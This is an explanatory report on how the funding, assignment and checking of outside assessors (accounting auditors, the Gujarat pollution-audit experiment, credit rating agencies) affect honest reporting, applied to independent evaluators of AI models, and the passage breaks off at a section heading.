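# How pay and assignment of third-party AI evaluators shape honest reporting

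## Why an outside assessor may shade its report

Many industries rely on outsiders to examine firms and report what they find. Accountants audit listed companies, inspectors measure factory discharge, garages test car exhaust, and in the past few years a small number of organisations have begun to test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The people who rely on these reports (investors, regulators, a factory's neighbours) mostly cannot look inside the firm themselves. Yet the firm often hires and pays the examiner, and can choose another next year if it dislikes the result, which can give the examiner a reason to shade the report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent teams repeat the measurements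 of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They found that 29% of reports made under the usual arrangement falsely showed pollution below the legal limit.

An assessor is an outside party, such as an auditor, inspector or rating agency, that examines a firm or product and reports on it. Its client is the firm it examines, and "client-pays" means that this firm chooses and pays the assessor. Shading is reporting a result more favourable to the client than the evidence warrants, deliberately or not. An assessor can shade a report by giving a wrong number, softening a finding, leaving one out, or agreeing to a narrow scope that excludes awkward questions. A false pass is a report that a firm or product meets a standard when it does not.

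In AI, a developer is a company that trains and releases models, and an AI evaluator is an assessor, independent of the developer, that tests a model or examines the developer's safety practices. Testing a model means running it on set tasks and scoring what it does. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. It often has little fixed structure, so a red-teamer who finds nothing may have tested a robust system or may have stopped too early. An audit of a developer's practices covers the company as well as the model, including how the company guards the model against theft, who decides on a release, and whether staff follow its published safety policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than forty authors, several of them employed by AI evaluators, distinguishes two activities within an audit. Verification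 confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Shading is easiest, and hardest to prove, where the assessor has discretion, and judging whether safeguards are "adequate" leaves far more discretion than checking a number.

An assessor's position depends on four decisions, each of which a regulator can change separately: who pays the assessor, who chooses it, how long it stays, and who checks its work. The main alternative to payment by the client is a central pool, a common fund that no single client controls. Clients can pay into a pool and still choose their assessors, or they can pay an assessor that a regulator picked by lot (random assignment). A rotation rule makes the assessor, or the person leading its work, leave a client after a set time. In a backcheck,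 a second party independently measures a sample of what the assessor measured. Accuracy pay rises or falls with how closely the assessor's reports match the backchecks.

### When shading pays

Suppose to begin with that the assessor knows exactly what it is doing and cares only about money. A critical report puts future work at risk: Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that companies become more likely to change auditors after receiving one. Shading then pays when the future business it protects is worth more than the chance of detection times the loss on detection. Write V for the value of the future business, a for the chance of keeping it after a lenient report, b for the chance after a harsh one, d for the chance of detection and L for the loss. The condition is

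(a − b) × V > d × L

Suppose a client is worth $500,000 to its assessor over five years. The assessor has a 90% chance of keeping the client after a lenient report and a 50% chance after a harsh one, so leniency is worth 0.4 × $500,000, or $200,000. If getting caught would cost the assessor $1 million in fines, lawsuits and lost clients, a 5% chance of detection has an expected cost of $50,000, which is too little to deter leniency. The chance of detection would have to reach 20% for the expected cost to match the gain. If it stayed at 5%, the loss from getting caught would have to rise to $4 million, and a small assessor may not have that much to lose.

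The four decisions act on different terms here. If the client has no say in who examines it next time, a and b are equal, the left side is zero, and any chance of detection is enough. Rotation shrinks V, because the business at stake ends on a known date. Backchecks raise d. Moving the fee to a central pool helps less if the client still chooses the assessor, since a lenient one remains more likely to get the work. Because d and L are multiplied, even a huge penalty has no effect if nobody checks. Gary Becker and George Stigler made a related argument in 1974, which Duflo and colleagues take up, that better-paid agents will be less corrupt if somebody supervises them. High pay gives an assessor more to lose if caught, so it deters shading only when there is some chance of detection.

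An assessor may shade its report to protect something other than its assessment fee. Accounting firms in the 1990s often accepted unprofitable audit fees for a year or two to win a client, and then had a strong reason to keep that client. They also sold their audit clients tax advice and consulting, and by 1999 services other than auditing brought the major firms 70% of their profits. AI evaluators, which are funded today by philanthropy and developers' payments, may want to protect their access to models, which even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can lose. Brundage and colleagues want an evaluator's pay never to depend on its results, but they say this is not enough, because the evaluator may still believe that future work, or access to the next model, depends on a favourable finding.

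The logic is much more certain than how far a exceeds b in real markets. Moore and colleagues, severe critics of the audit profession, concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality.

### Shading without intent

The calculation assumes an assessor who knows the honest answer and then decides whether to give it. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Max Bazerman and two co-authors argued that bias usually enters earlier, while the auditor is still weighing the evidence, so the auditor sincerely reports a slanted judgement.

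Their closest evidence came from experiments with a simulated lawsuit. Participants played plaintiff or defendant, read the same file on a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and predicted how much a judge had already awarded. Plaintiffs predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did. Neither paying people for accurate predictions nor having them write an essay for the other side measurably changed the gap. When the experimenters explained the bias and tested people on the explanation, participants came to expect it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias did fall substantially when people learned their role only after reading the file, and almost all of those pairs settled quickly. This suggests that the bias forms while people read.

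Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five short cases on which US accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as whether to book revenue now or later. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about once in 27 tries if the role made no difference). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eight percentage points is a modest bias, and these were cases on paper. But the study also involved no real client, fee or friendship, and the auditors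 had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, the same researchers had members of the public act as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Each agent also wrote down a private estimate of the company's value, which only the experimenter saw, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had set. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Whether an agent received a flat fee, a share of the principal's gains or the hope of future business made no significant difference to these private estimates. Buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about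 $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure. The result on pay is weak evidence because the experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six conditions and playing for a few dollars, and could easily have missed a real effect. An agent for a buyer is also more openly partisan than any assessor.

Moore and colleagues, in the 2006 article, use the term "moral seduction" for the gradual process that they think leads from slightly biased judgements to false passes. In the first year, an auditor allows a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes a little past the edge, and the auditor can't object without admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth both are hiding what happened. This sequence is a hypothesis about how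 such cases unfold, written with Enron in mind, and not a record of an actual case. It depends on rules vague enough for a lenient reading to feel reasonable, and on an auditor who knows the people a harsh report would hurt but will never meet the investors a lenient one might ruin. Both conditions are easy to recognise in other fields, and AI evaluation certainly meets the first, since there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria yet for auditing the most capable systems.

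If much shading is of this kind, penalties will do less than the inequality implies, because people who think they are being fair do not see themselves as taking a risk. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein's statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says: "Forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions." It argues that disclosure would not help either, since the public underestimates the bias as much as auditors do, and that the only remedy is to remove the conflict of interest. That seems to go further than the evidence. Even the auditors who imagined themselves working for the company rejected its accounting about seven times in ten. Moore and colleagues themselves also allow that some kinds of accountability improve judgement, such as when people must soon answer to someone close by whose expertise they respect and whose opinion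 they cannot guess in advance.

### Reputation as a restraint

An older, more relaxed view is that assessors have too much to lose by shading their reports. An assessor sells credibility, so a clean report from a firm known for shading is worth little to investors, and therefore to the client who wants to impress them. In the early 1980s, DeAngelo and Simunic each argued that large audit firms in particular ought to stand up to client pressure. In the terms used above, reputation adds lost business from the assessor's other clients to L. An assessor with twenty clients like the invented one has $10 million of business. If one exposed false pass drove away 10% of it, the loss would be $1 million, as in the example. At 40%, the loss would be $4 million, and even a 5% chance of detection would cancel the gain from leniency.

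Research on whether bigger firms resist client pressure better has been inconclusive, and two studies from the 1980s found no effect of size. Moore and colleagues accept that accounting firms have a real interest in protecting their reputations, but doubt that a distant and uncertain loss can outweigh an immediate one. They note that a 1995 US law had reduced the legal threat by limiting each defendant in a securities fraud case to its own share of the damages. They add that a partner whose career rests on one large account suffers most of the harm from losing it, while the damage from a scandal falls on everyone in the firm. Arthur Andersen had about as much reputation to protect as any assessor could. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) describe how its internal ethics body, the Professional Standards Group, lost influence as its salesmen gained it, and when the group objected to the accounts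 of the energy company Enron, Andersen's top management overruled it.

The argument continued after the case. In a 2006 exchange in a management journal, Nelson argued, according to the critics' summary, that people should trust the auditing profession and gather more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk.

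Both sides could probably agree that reputation should keep assessors honest only when clients or readers can tell an accurate report from a shaded one soon enough to matter, and can reward the accurate assessor. A client that wants a pass will not reward accuracy unless its own investors, customers or regulator insist on it. If clients can tell which assessors are lenient but readers cannot, the assessor with a reputation for leniency wins the business.

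Parts of AI evaluation come close to meeting these conditions. Once a model is public, other researchers can often rerun a published test within days. Much of the rest does not. Developers and AI evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts, and according to Brundage and colleagues the evaluator's identity sometimes stays secret too, so readers have nobody to credit or blame. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model cannot help to make a biological weapon, nobody may find out until somebody tries, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

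## The Gujarat experiment with auditors' pay, assignment and checking

A second team can find errors in a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney or drain again a few days later. This allowed Duflo and colleagues to test in the field the effects of changing how auditors are paid, assigned and checked. They worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants in one of India's most industrial states. For two years, they put a randomly chosen half of their sample under a new system and left the other half under the old one. When they published their results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

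### The old system

In 1995, farmers sued the state government for doing nothing to stop the dumping of effluent and sewage into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded in 1996 by requiring plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and air emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

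The system included safeguards against conflicts of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. If the Board found a report inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void the auditor's reports on other plants. Auditors were handing out false passes even though the rules already included rotation and a severe penalty. Rotation was clearly not enough where a plant could choose a lenient successor and hardly anyone repeated the measurements, though nobody knows whether the audits would have been worse without it.

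The fees suggest that auditors did little measuring. Plants under the old system paid about INR 24,000 (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about INR 40,000, mostly for sampling and laboratory analysis, and around nine in ten of the plants studied were textile plants. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as INR 10,000. An auditor could most easily offer that price by skipping some of the samples and making up the readings.

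Honest auditors had trouble competing with this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a longer report to their funder, that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business and moved into consulting because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. The Board did not trust the audit reports and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board was not following up on them, and lost.

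### What the researchers changed

The researchers started with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that looked eligible for audits. They randomly split the plants in each region into two groups, then applied the same eligibility criteria to both groups and dropped the plants that failed. Of the 473 plants left, 233 came under the new system (the treatment group) and 240 stayed under the old one (the control group).

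Each year the researchers invited every certified auditor to take part in the new system. More auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, and they were assigned to plants at random. Each plant had to accept its assigned auditor. The auditor received a flat INR 45,000 from a central pool of research money, whatever the report contained. Technical staff from engineering colleges then backchecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit. The colleges could not audit plants of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. The auditors knew the odds of a backcheck from the start, but in the first year nobody told them what would happen if the results were bad. In the second year the researchers added pay for accuracy.

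The fee of INR 45,000 was almost twice the going rate, but it did not make honest auditing especially lucrative. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who started taking the measurements instead of skipping them would spend about INR 26,000 more on travel, sampling and analysis, and would receive on average only INR 21,000 more. Costs varied from plant to plant, so some auditors still came out ahead, but for most the higher fee covered the work and left little extra profit. It is therefore unlikely that auditors reported honestly only because they feared losing well-paid work.

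To measure how wrong the old audits were, the researchers also had the same colleges backcheck a sample of control plants after the last audit season of 2010. The auditors there had no warning that this might happen, and the results affected nobody's pay. The researchers picked many of these plants because their auditors also worked in the treatment group, so the control figures represent those auditors better than they represent the market as a whole.

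Plants knew in advance when an auditor was coming and could run their filters or ease off the boilers for the day, but they did not know when a backcheck was coming. Some of the gap between the audit and backcheck readings may therefore come from plants that really were cleaner on the day of the audit. This can't explain most of the gap, because auditors also announced their visits in the treatment group, where the gap nearly closed.

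### The accuracy score

The researchers calculated an auditor's accuracy in three steps. For each pollutant they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings (a measure of how widely a pollutant varies between plants). This puts pollutants with different units on a single scale. They then averaged the differences for six water pollutants and, separately, for three air pollutants. Finally they took the average of these two numbers:

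score = ½ × (average water difference + average air difference)

(The formula printed in the article has sums where the text describes averages.) A score of zero means the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average, and a negative score means the auditor reported too little pollution. Since air and water count equally, each of the three air pollutants has twice the weight of each of the six water pollutants.

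Biochemical oxygen demand measures how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river. For plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was 203. If an auditor reports 27 and a backcheck finds 230, the difference is −203, or −1 standard deviation. Even a difference of 0.15 standard deviations is about as large as the legal limit.

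Pay depended on an auditor's rank for accuracy. The least accurate quarter received INR 35,000 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000 and the most accurate half INR 52,500, which kept the average at INR 45,000. An auditor who moved from the bottom quarter to the top half earned 50% more per audit.

The differences keep their plus and minus signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the auditor who wrote 27 instead of 230 also writes 503 at a plant where the true reading is 300, the second error is +1 standard deviation and the two average zero. The first plant gets a false pass, the second fails as it would have anyway, and the auditor looks perfectly accurate. Doing this on purpose would have been risky, because the auditor did not know which fifth of the readings the colleges would repeat. A sloppy auditor benefits more reliably, since guesses that are too high about as often as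 they are too low also average near zero.

The score therefore detects bias better than carelessness. Dropping the signs before averaging would catch both, but it would also penalise honest auditors for real changes in pollution between the two visits, which can be large over ten days. The signed average is a defensible choice for a regulator worried mainly about lenient reports. If individual verdicts matter a great deal, it is a poor choice on its own, and the regulator should also count false passes.

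### What the auditors reported

In the control group, 7% of audit readings for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, exceeded the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with 59% of backcheck readings. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the backchecks. Plants spending just enough on filters to comply would not explain the cluster in the auditors' readings, because the backcheck readings would then have clustered there too.

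The backchecks also found more very low readings than the audits did, so the audits made some clean plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Inventing a reading seems quite different from being biased while weighing ambiguous evidence, because the auditor knows the reading is made up.

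The new system made the audits far more accurate. The table shows how many percentage points higher the pass rate was in audits than in backchecks of the same plants at the end of the second year.

| Pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Water | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Air | 31.1 | −3.4 |

The finding that false passes fell by about 80% comes from the first row. The excess of passes disappeared for air pollutants, but more than a third of it remained for water pollutants, which had prompted the audits. Some clustering also remained, with auditors under the new system putting 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

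These figures are differences between two pass rates, so a false pass at one plant and a false fail at another cancel out here too. The negative number for air means that auditors reported slightly fewer passes than the backcheckers. The real share of false passes is therefore probably above 29% under the old system and above 5% under the new one. But only a very odd pattern of errors could produce a change this large without a big improvement in honesty.

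Missing reports could also cause error, because between 26% and 36% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to submit one. Reweighting the data to resemble all the plants, including those that submitted nothing, shrinks the estimated fall in false passes from 23 to 19 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

The new system also reduced the size of the misreporting. Under the old system, the average audit reading was 0.30 standard deviations below the backcheck, and the new system removed about 70% of that gap.

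### The same auditors in both groups

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in 2009, and 15 did in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared readings within each of these firms and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at treated plants than at control plants. The difference across all firms was 15 points. The same firms kept hiding pollution at plants under the old system while reporting it at plants under the new one.

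Because the difference appears within a single firm, it can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. If higher income had given firms the means to do better work, or if they had behaved better because they were in a study, their reports on control plants should have improved too. Incompetence is also a poor explanation, because these firms evidently had the equipment and skill to measure pollution when they had a reason to.

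The comparison follows firms rather than individual auditors, so it cannot rule out that a firm with several teams sent its most careful team to the plants where somebody might check. That would still be a response to the new incentives, but fewer people would have changed their behavior. The comparison is also less precise for the gap between audits and backchecks, which is available only for the last season. The estimated improvement in that gap within firms is 0.15 standard deviations, about half the original gap, with a p-value of 0.12.

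### What the plants did about it

More honest reports do little for people downstream unless the plants pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants and found that treated plants polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than control plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives this as a 28% cut in emissions of air and water pollutants. The drop was mainly in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for air pollution was 0.05 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from no change.

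The headline estimate of 0.21 standard deviations also depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped every reading at the level that only the top 0.5% exceeded, the estimate fell to 0.14. Capping the top 1% lowered it to 0.11. They argue against capping because these plants had long records of violations and their other pollutants were also far above average, so the readings were probably genuine. That argument is fair, but "between 0.1 and 0.2" is a better summary than 0.21 because a few plants can halve the estimate.

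Compliance with the law was barely higher in the treatment group than in the control group, where 57% of readings were within the legal limit. The difference was less than three percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The cuts in pollution came almost entirely from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, and the estimated effect on cleaner readings was close to zero.

The Board's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had much less to fear from an honest audit than plants far over it. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour where the Board was prepared to act on them.

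The same researchers also tested additional government inspections. In a preliminary analysis, they found that roughly doubling inspections led the Board to cite plants for violations more than twice as often, but did not significantly reduce pollution. The estimated reduction was about half that from better audits, though the two estimates are too uncertain to show that audits work better than inspections.

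### Was it worth the money?

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced cleaner air and water worth about $7,300, for a net gain of $6,000. They call these numbers far from definitive, for reasons they give in their longer report to 3ie. They found no good estimates of the harm from these pollutants in India, so they used the charges that China and Colombia levy on polluters as a stand-in for what a society would pay to avoid the pollution. More than 60% of the estimated benefit came from reducing particulates in the air, although the experiment did not establish that air pollution as a whole fell. The researchers also had only rough data on what plants spent to clean up. In that report, they could not rule out that the new system had left society no better off.

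The administrative costs are more certain. Backchecking a fifth of the audits cost about $180 per plant per year, or a little under a fifth of the audit fee, and the extra work of doing the audits properly cost about $400. A regulator could weigh these costs against the value of knowing which plants were breaking the law, whatever it thinks of the Chinese and Colombian charges.

### Which part did the work?

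The researchers introduced their changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show what random assignment, a central pool, backchecks or accuracy pay would achieve alone. This is its main weakness as a guide for anyone who can afford or enforce only one or two of these changes.

Duflo and colleagues explain why they think each part needs the others. A central pool does little if the plant still picks the auditor, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks the work, since the auditor can hand part of the fee back to the client. Even with backchecks, a reputation for leniency still brings in business if the plant does the hiring. If the regulator assigns auditors at random but lets the fee fall below the cost of the measurements, the auditor still has a reason to skip them. The experiment did not test this reasoning about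 incentives. Bribes, which the earlier inequality leaves out, are harder to arrange under random assignment but still possible.

Accuracy pay began later than the other changes, so its effect is easier to isolate. In the treatment group, reported pollution fell gradually during 2009, rose sharply at the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began, and then gradually fell again. In the control group it stayed flat. After allowing for a straight-line trend in each group, Duflo and colleagues estimated the jump at 0.257 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.092. Allowing for curved trends raises the estimate slightly, to 0.284. Auditors had usually reported too little pollution, so the higher readings were probably more accurate.

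The timing suggests that accuracy pay helped, but nobody randomised when it began, and other things changed that January. The researchers showed auditors their first-year scores, which could have improved their work even without a bonus. Plants also drew their auditors afresh, and the number of audit firms working in the treatment group rose from 18 to 27. Duflo and colleagues take the drift within each year as a sign that plants were cleaning up, and the later survey supports them, but the drift may also have come from auditors who grew more lenient with each visit and were then replaced. Accuracy pay probably helped, but how much of the 0.257 is due to it is unknown.

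Some improvement came without it, though. Auditors in the treatment group reported more pollution from the first season onwards, when backchecks had no announced consequences. When the colleges began to visit control plants at the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had a client backchecked also became more accurate in their reports on other control plants. The accuracy of auditors in the treatment group, who had faced backchecks for nearly two years, did not change. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it fits the idea that auditors under the old system had assumed nobody would check their reports.

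The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that its effects could fade, for example if backcheckers began to collude with auditors. The colleges that did the backchecks had no history of colluding with the auditors when the experiment began, but a permanent system would give both sides time to start.

### Honest auditors in a dishonest market

Some auditors reported accurately even under the old system, which would be surprising if every client wanted a pass. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used the control-group backchecks to measure the accuracy of each of 17 audit firms. Fifteen understated pollution on average, seven by a statistically significant amount. The worst firm was off by 1.5 standard deviations, and the best showed no bias.

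The more accurate firms seem to have earned more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about INR 2,800 more per audit than one at the 25th, or 12% of the average fee, and about INR 9,200 more for consulting work. With only 17 firms, neither difference is statistically significant. There is clearer evidence that plants with an auditor at the 75th percentile received 22% fewer costly sanctions, such as closure or loss of electricity, than plants with one at the 25th. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for how polluting the Board had found each plant to be before the experiment.

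Their explanation is that cleaner plants paid for an honest auditor to show the Board that they had little to hide. The head of the Board had told them that the Board could tell good auditors from bad ones. Reputation therefore worked roughly as its defenders say it should when the reader could tell the difference and the client had good results to report. It supported a niche for honest auditors but did not stop the rest of the market from selling false passes. The dirtiest plants, whose audits mattered most, had no reason to hire an honest auditor.

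### What Gujarat adopted

The Board's leadership approved a reform based on the experiment in 2012, before the article appeared. Because the audits rested on a court order, the High Court had to agree to any change, and the new rules took effect only in January 2015. Since then, the Board's software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and neither the auditors nor the Board's staff have any say in the match. Fees are fixed in advance. According to J-PAL, which does not mention a central pool, the plants pay these fees themselves. The researchers had suggested that the Board could collect money from the plants in a central pool and use it to pay for both the audits and the backchecks.

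The Board did not introduce backchecks with the other reforms. The plan approved in 2012 included rechecks by academic auditors, but 3ie found that as of 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves and not sending anyone to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the Board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the others for later. 3ie guesses that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, caused the delay.

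Gujarat kept random assignment and the fixed fee but left out the checks that would let a regulator discover false reports. By the researchers' own reasoning, this is risky because a plant that can no longer choose a lenient auditor can still offer money to the one it gets, and nobody is likely to notice. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how accurate the audits have been since 2015, so the 80% fall in false passes can be credited only to the experiment, not to the policy that followed.

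Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme but changed nothing. They had no third-party audits to reform, and as of 2019 national rules required their plants only to certify their own compliance once a year.

### India's rules of 2025

National rules have since gone further, at least on paper. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. They create a profession of registered environment auditors under a designated agency, which certifies them, monitors their performance and can discipline them. The audits supplement government inspections.

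Rule 13 is the one that resembles the Gujarat experiment. It requires "a random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects, subject only to the conflict-of-interest provisions in rule 12, which, among other things, bar an auditor from having a financial interest in the project or auditing its own earlier work. Yet an auditor's duties under rule 3(x) include audits carried out "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the project's owner), and rule 12 also refers to tasks that the owner assigns. Perhaps the owner is meant to order the audit while the agency draws the auditor by lot, or perhaps the drafters had additional, voluntary audits in mind. If neither is the case, the new rules still allow the old arrangement, in which the owner chooses the auditor. Who assigns the audit also affects access, because rule 4 gives auditors the authority to enter premises and take samples only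 when a government body has assigned the audit.

The size of the audit fee and the way it is paid are still undecided. Rule 14 leaves both to guidelines from the central government, so the rules neither create a central pool nor forbid owners from paying auditors directly. They contain no backchecks, accuracy pay or rotation. The closest check is rule 16, under which a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's, but that helps only where an official has examined the same project. Falsifying or concealing data counts as professional misconduct, and auditors can lose their registration for it, a penalty similar to one Gujarat had in 1996.

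In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said that the government had developed a complete process for third-party audits and had made them mandatory for companies with environmental permits. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (ANI, 2026) does not quote him on guidelines, fees or audits already under way. It is unclear whether the ministry has issued the guidelines or whether any auditor has started work under the rules. The fee set in the guidelines will matter a great deal, because in Gujarat the usual fee did not cover the cost of taking the samples.

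## Who pays the assessor, how much and for what

Arguments about independence often fail to distinguish four features of a fee. The first is its source, such as the client, the report's readers or a central pool. The second is its level, which may or may not cover the cost of the work. The third is whether it depends on the result, as when the assessor is paid only if the client passes. The fourth is its share of the assessor's income: a $100,000 fee is half the income of an assessor with two such clients, but 0.5% for one with 200. A regulator that changes one feature can leave the others as they were. For example, a flat fee from a central pool may still be too low to cover the work, and even a generous flat fee may come from a client the assessor can't afford to lose.

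### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies are a rare case in which the source of the fee changed. Agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to "junk", and investors use the grade to decide what interest to demand. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

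For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, then rose to match them. Jiang and colleagues estimated the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

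Comparing S&P with Moody's controls for anything that affected both agencies equally, such as a recession, but not for changes that affected S&P more. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* attributes inflated ratings to rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced in 1975, which gave selected agencies more market power. Companies with a given rating were more likely to default if they had received it after the rules than before. The rules were introduced close to the time of S&P's switch, so they could also explain the closing gap, but only if they loosened S&P's standards more than Moody's. They also would not obviously explain why S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality.

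Higher ratings may still be accurate, though. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. An issuer that has a contract with an agency can give it confidential information. The agencies' more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher later profits for issuers. On this reading, S&P's ratings had been too low when it had less information. Both accounts could be partly right, since better information could improve ratings overall while the fee biased some of them upward. An AI evaluator faces the same trade-off when the client paying it also decides how much of the model it may see.

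Neither study separates the effect of who pays the agency from the effect of who chooses it. An agency funded by subscriptions can publish a rating without the issuer's permission. When agencies switched to charging issuers, they needed issuers to hire them, so issuers gained the power to withhold work as well as the obligation to pay for it. The rise in ratings may owe more to that power than to the payment.

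### A competitor that investors pay

Egan-Jones, a rating agency that still charges investors, gradually began to cover companies that S&P already rated. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, examined how S&P's ratings of each company changed after Egan-Jones began covering it. The data covered 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. Xia estimated each company's default risk with a standard financial model and checked how closely S&P's ratings followed it. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the paper, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to that risk after Egan-Jones arrived. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, presumably because the downgrades were more informative.

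Egan-Jones decided which companies to cover and when, so it may have begun covering a company just as everyone was starting to scrutinize that company more. Xia answers that S&P responded only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating, which is hard to explain if S&P was simply copying its rival. This is weaker evidence against another possibility, that Egan-Jones noticed bad news first and S&P would have caught up anyway.

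With those reservations, the comparison shows how a client-paid assessor behaves when somebody outside the client's control publishes a second opinion, but not how S&P would behave if investors paid it. Xia's explanation is that S&P became more worried about its reputation. Earlier research had found the opposite effect when Fitch, a third agency that issuers pay, entered the market. The ratings of S&P and Moody's became less informative and friendlier to issuers. Competition for the client's fee seems to make assessors more lenient, though a competitor that doesn't want the fee may have the opposite effect.

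Direct comparisons of accuracy do not consistently favour either investor-paid or issuer-paid agencies. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is investor-paid, with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and at best equally accurate. According to the summary in *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015), Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) found that Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, was timelier and more accurate than Moody's. With so few agencies to compare, differences in staff and methods can easily hide any effect of who pays.

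Readers who pay for an assessment can also want a particular answer. A fund that already holds a bond might dislike a downgrade as much as the issuer does. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports preliminary evidence that investors' preferences bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from the company's wider investor base can counteract this. Changing who pays may therefore only change the direction of the pressure, so it is worth asking which result any payer, including a government or an insurer, would prefer.

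### Clients that bring more business

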